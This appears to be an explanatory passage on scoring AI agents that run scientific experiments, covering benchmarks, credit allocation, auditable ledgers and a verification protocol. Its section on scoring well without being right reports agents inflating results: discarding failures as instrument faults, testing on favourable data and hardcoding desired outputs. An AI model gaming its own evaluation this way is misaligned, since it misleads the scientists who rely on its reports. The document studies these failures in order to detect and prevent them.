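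Choosing the next experiment may be harder for agents than interpreting the last one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and commits to a next step. The scorer then applies 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. With only 20 tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the difference between them doesn't show which agent is better.

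Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores are low partly because the team reworked any task that a model passed too easily. An agent that proposed a better experiment than the laboratory's own would also lose points.

Simulated science avoids this last problem because its designers know the true answer. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) gives an AI system called Albert up to 24 hours in a virtual world to discover its scientific rules using simulated instruments. ARIA says the benchmark tests how a system searches under controlled rules, not whether it can make discoveries in a real laboratory. A simulation also leaves out contamination, drift and any phase its designers did not think of.

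### Separate credit for idea, execution and interpretation

In each of these evaluations, the AI did only part of the work.

| Evaluation | What the AI contributed | What people or machines contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 240 syntheses | A ranking of existing recipes | Chemists ran the syntheses; software and a specialist read the patterns |
| Scorpion binders | The designs and most of the selection | People wrote the prompts and helped add 31 designs; two companies made and measured the proteins |
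| BioBasicsBench | The interpretation | People had run the experiments |
| LabBench | The next experiment | People had run the earlier experiments and written the records |
| AISLE | The choice and revision of experiments, and inferences from the data | Automated equipment carried them out |

When an agent proposes experiments, carries them out and reads the results, a scorer can assess each part separately by having experts do some of the others. Suppose an agent proposes 100 recipes. An expert team carries them out, reads the results and finds that 60 work, so the score for ideas is 60 per cent. When the agent's own robots follow the same recipes, only 45 produce the target, so poor execution has lost a quarter of the potential successes. The agent then reads its own data and reports 54 successes, 42 of them real and 12 false.

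The agent would announce a hit rate of 54 per cent. Its true rate is 45 per cent, and it wrongly confirmed 12 of the 55 failures, or 22 per cent. Reading failures as successes has hidden much of the poor execution. The three results also need different remedies. Better robots could rescue the 15 recipes that the robots spoiled, but reducing the false confirmations would take a better reader.

Credit is harder to divide in a team. In the synchrotron experiments that Luthra and colleagues audited, between 44 and 52 per cent of decisions drew on another participant's ideas or evidence. One scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text but made about a third of the decisions on ideas that the team settled in a later message.

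### How an agent can score well without being right

An agent that controls the measurement can raise its score in ways that have little to do with the sample. It can scan only the angles where the target and its rival have the same peaks, or repeat a test until the result is favourable. It can also dismiss failures as instrument faults. If 40 of 100 syntheses succeed and the agent discards 30 of the 60 failures this way, the reported hit rate rises from 40 to 57 per cent. Some of those faults may be real, so a scorer needs a rule that applies equally to successes and failures, such as repeating every run in which the furnace left its set temperature range.

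An agent rewarded for confirmed targets may learn whichever habits lead to confirmations, without intending to deceive. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which agents had to improve scientific machine-learning models. When the agents could score their own work, they inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the desired outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues then had a separate agent score the work on data the first agent had not seen, and another agent check each claimed gain against the record.

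An honest report can also be wrong because the agent checked the wrong thing. In one of the synchrotron sessions, the scientist wanted measurement points as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent confirmed that the software had the right setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and another agent found and corrected the faulty code. A scorer who relied on the agent's confirmation, or even on the settings file, would have missed the problem.

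### What an auditable record holds

A final report is rarely enough to detect such problems. Luthra and colleagues cite research in which auditors were much better at finding failures in AI-written science when they had the full logs and code as well as the manuscript. Zitnik proposes that an AI system keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. In practice, the record also needs to include the commands and the raw data.

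*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger with a separate entry for each observation, proposed action, safety decision, command and device response. Each entry has a timestamp and links to the entries that caused it. The order in which messages arrive can't establish what caused what, because instruments' clocks drift and some messages arrive late. The ledger therefore also records the differences between clocks. With these links, a reviewer can tell a bad proposal from a good one that the safety software blocked or a device failed to carry out.

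Two of the proposed rules directly affect hit rates. If the software rejects an action because the agent's confidence is too low, the ledger records an abstention, separately from equipment retries, and the attempt still counts in the totals. Evaluators must also report any manual intervention. Zhang and colleagues have built an initial version of the control software but have not yet validated the system's safety and performance on laboratory hardware.

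Luthra and colleagues audited more than 50 hours of real experiments over three sessions at the synchrotron. Their software extracts ideas, decisions, findings and corrections from the team's messages. It links each decision to the idea behind it, the change in the code and the result. At least two of three automated checkers must accept each link. For corrections, the audit also records who introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. More than one participant was involved in 59 to 68 per cent of corrections.

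These labels are approximate. On a sample of 60 messages that deliberately included hard cases, two people agreed only moderately about each message's purpose, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI models confirmed 79 to 94 per cent of the complete chains they checked, while a human annotator confirmed 62 to 86 per cent. An auditor should therefore use the labels to find relevant messages, and check the messages themselves in a dispute.

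For a scorer, the most useful entries are those that would expose the errors described above.

| Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The claim, its rivals and the threshold, with the time | Whether the agent changed the claim after seeing the data |
| Every attempt, including abandoned and rejected ones | The denominator |
| Commands and the devices' raw responses | Whether the equipment did what the agent reported |
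| Raw measurements, calibration and instrument settings | Whether another program gives the same answer |
| Each version of the analysis code and its result | Whether the agent changed the analysis until the target passed |
| Human interventions | How much of the credit belongs to people |

The agent should not be able to edit these entries. A laboratory also needs physical checks, because even a complete record from a misaligned instrument will contain inaccurate data.

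### A scoring protocol

The following order puts the steps that are hardest to repair afterwards first.

1. Before the synthesis, the laboratory records the exact claim and its known rivals, the threshold for success, the maximum number of attempts and the rule for calling a result inconclusive.
2. Known positive and negative samples go through the same instruments and software as the new ones. The negatives should include close rivals and unreacted powders.
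3. A person or program that does not know the target reads the data, with the known samples mixed in.
4. The laboratory makes fresh batches of every claimed success, and another laboratory makes at least one if the claim is that the recipe works elsewhere.
5. A second modality tests the particular feature on which the claim and its rivals differ.
6. Somebody outside the team re-analyses the raw data and can publish a different verdict.

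The second step needs many negative samples. If the rate of false confirmations is f, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 30 negative samples and no false confirmations, f could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, because a rate that high would produce this result 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of real successes and one target in five really forms. If f were 9.5 per cent, only about 70 per cent of confirmed targets would be genuine. Seeing no false confirmations in 100 negative samples would lower the limit on f to about 3 per cent, and at that rate about 88 per cent of confirmed targets would be genuine.

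The A-Lab's 17-day run of 355 experiments gives an idea of the extra work involved. Making two more batches of each of its 40 reported successes would take 80 runs. If 30 negative and 10 positive samples each took as much robot time as an ordinary experiment, they would bring the extra runs to 120, about a third of the original number, and the campaign would last nearly six days longer. The human work would take more time. If each claim needed two hours for a blind reading, five for a second measurement and two for outside re-analysis, 40 claims would take 360 hours, or nine working weeks for one person.

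Checking a random sample of claims would be cheaper but could miss wrong ones. If nine of the 40 claims were wrong, an outsider who examined ten at random would miss all nine about 5 per cent of the time. A laboratory could reasonably examine every claim of a new material and only a sample of the rest.

Fixing the rivals in advance could also make an unexpected discovery harder to report. The protocol should let anyone add a rival or propose a new claim after seeing the data, as long as the record shows when. The original claim keeps its verdict, and any new claim needs a fresh sample. Removing a rival should require evidence against it.

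Outside re-analysis conflicts with secrecy, which companies want for commercial reasons and benchmark designers need for scientific ones. The Altrove team named only one of its eight materials so that future language models could not learn the answers from the paper. It could therefore publish an example of a fitted pattern for only that material, and outsiders have to trust the specialist's judgment on the other seven. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine all the raw patterns without putting the answers online.

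Some scientists may also object that few human chemists meet this standard, which is a reason to put human results through the same protocol. If the blind readers received samples from both experienced chemists and the agent, the laboratory would learn how often each group's claims failed and have a human baseline for the agent's score.
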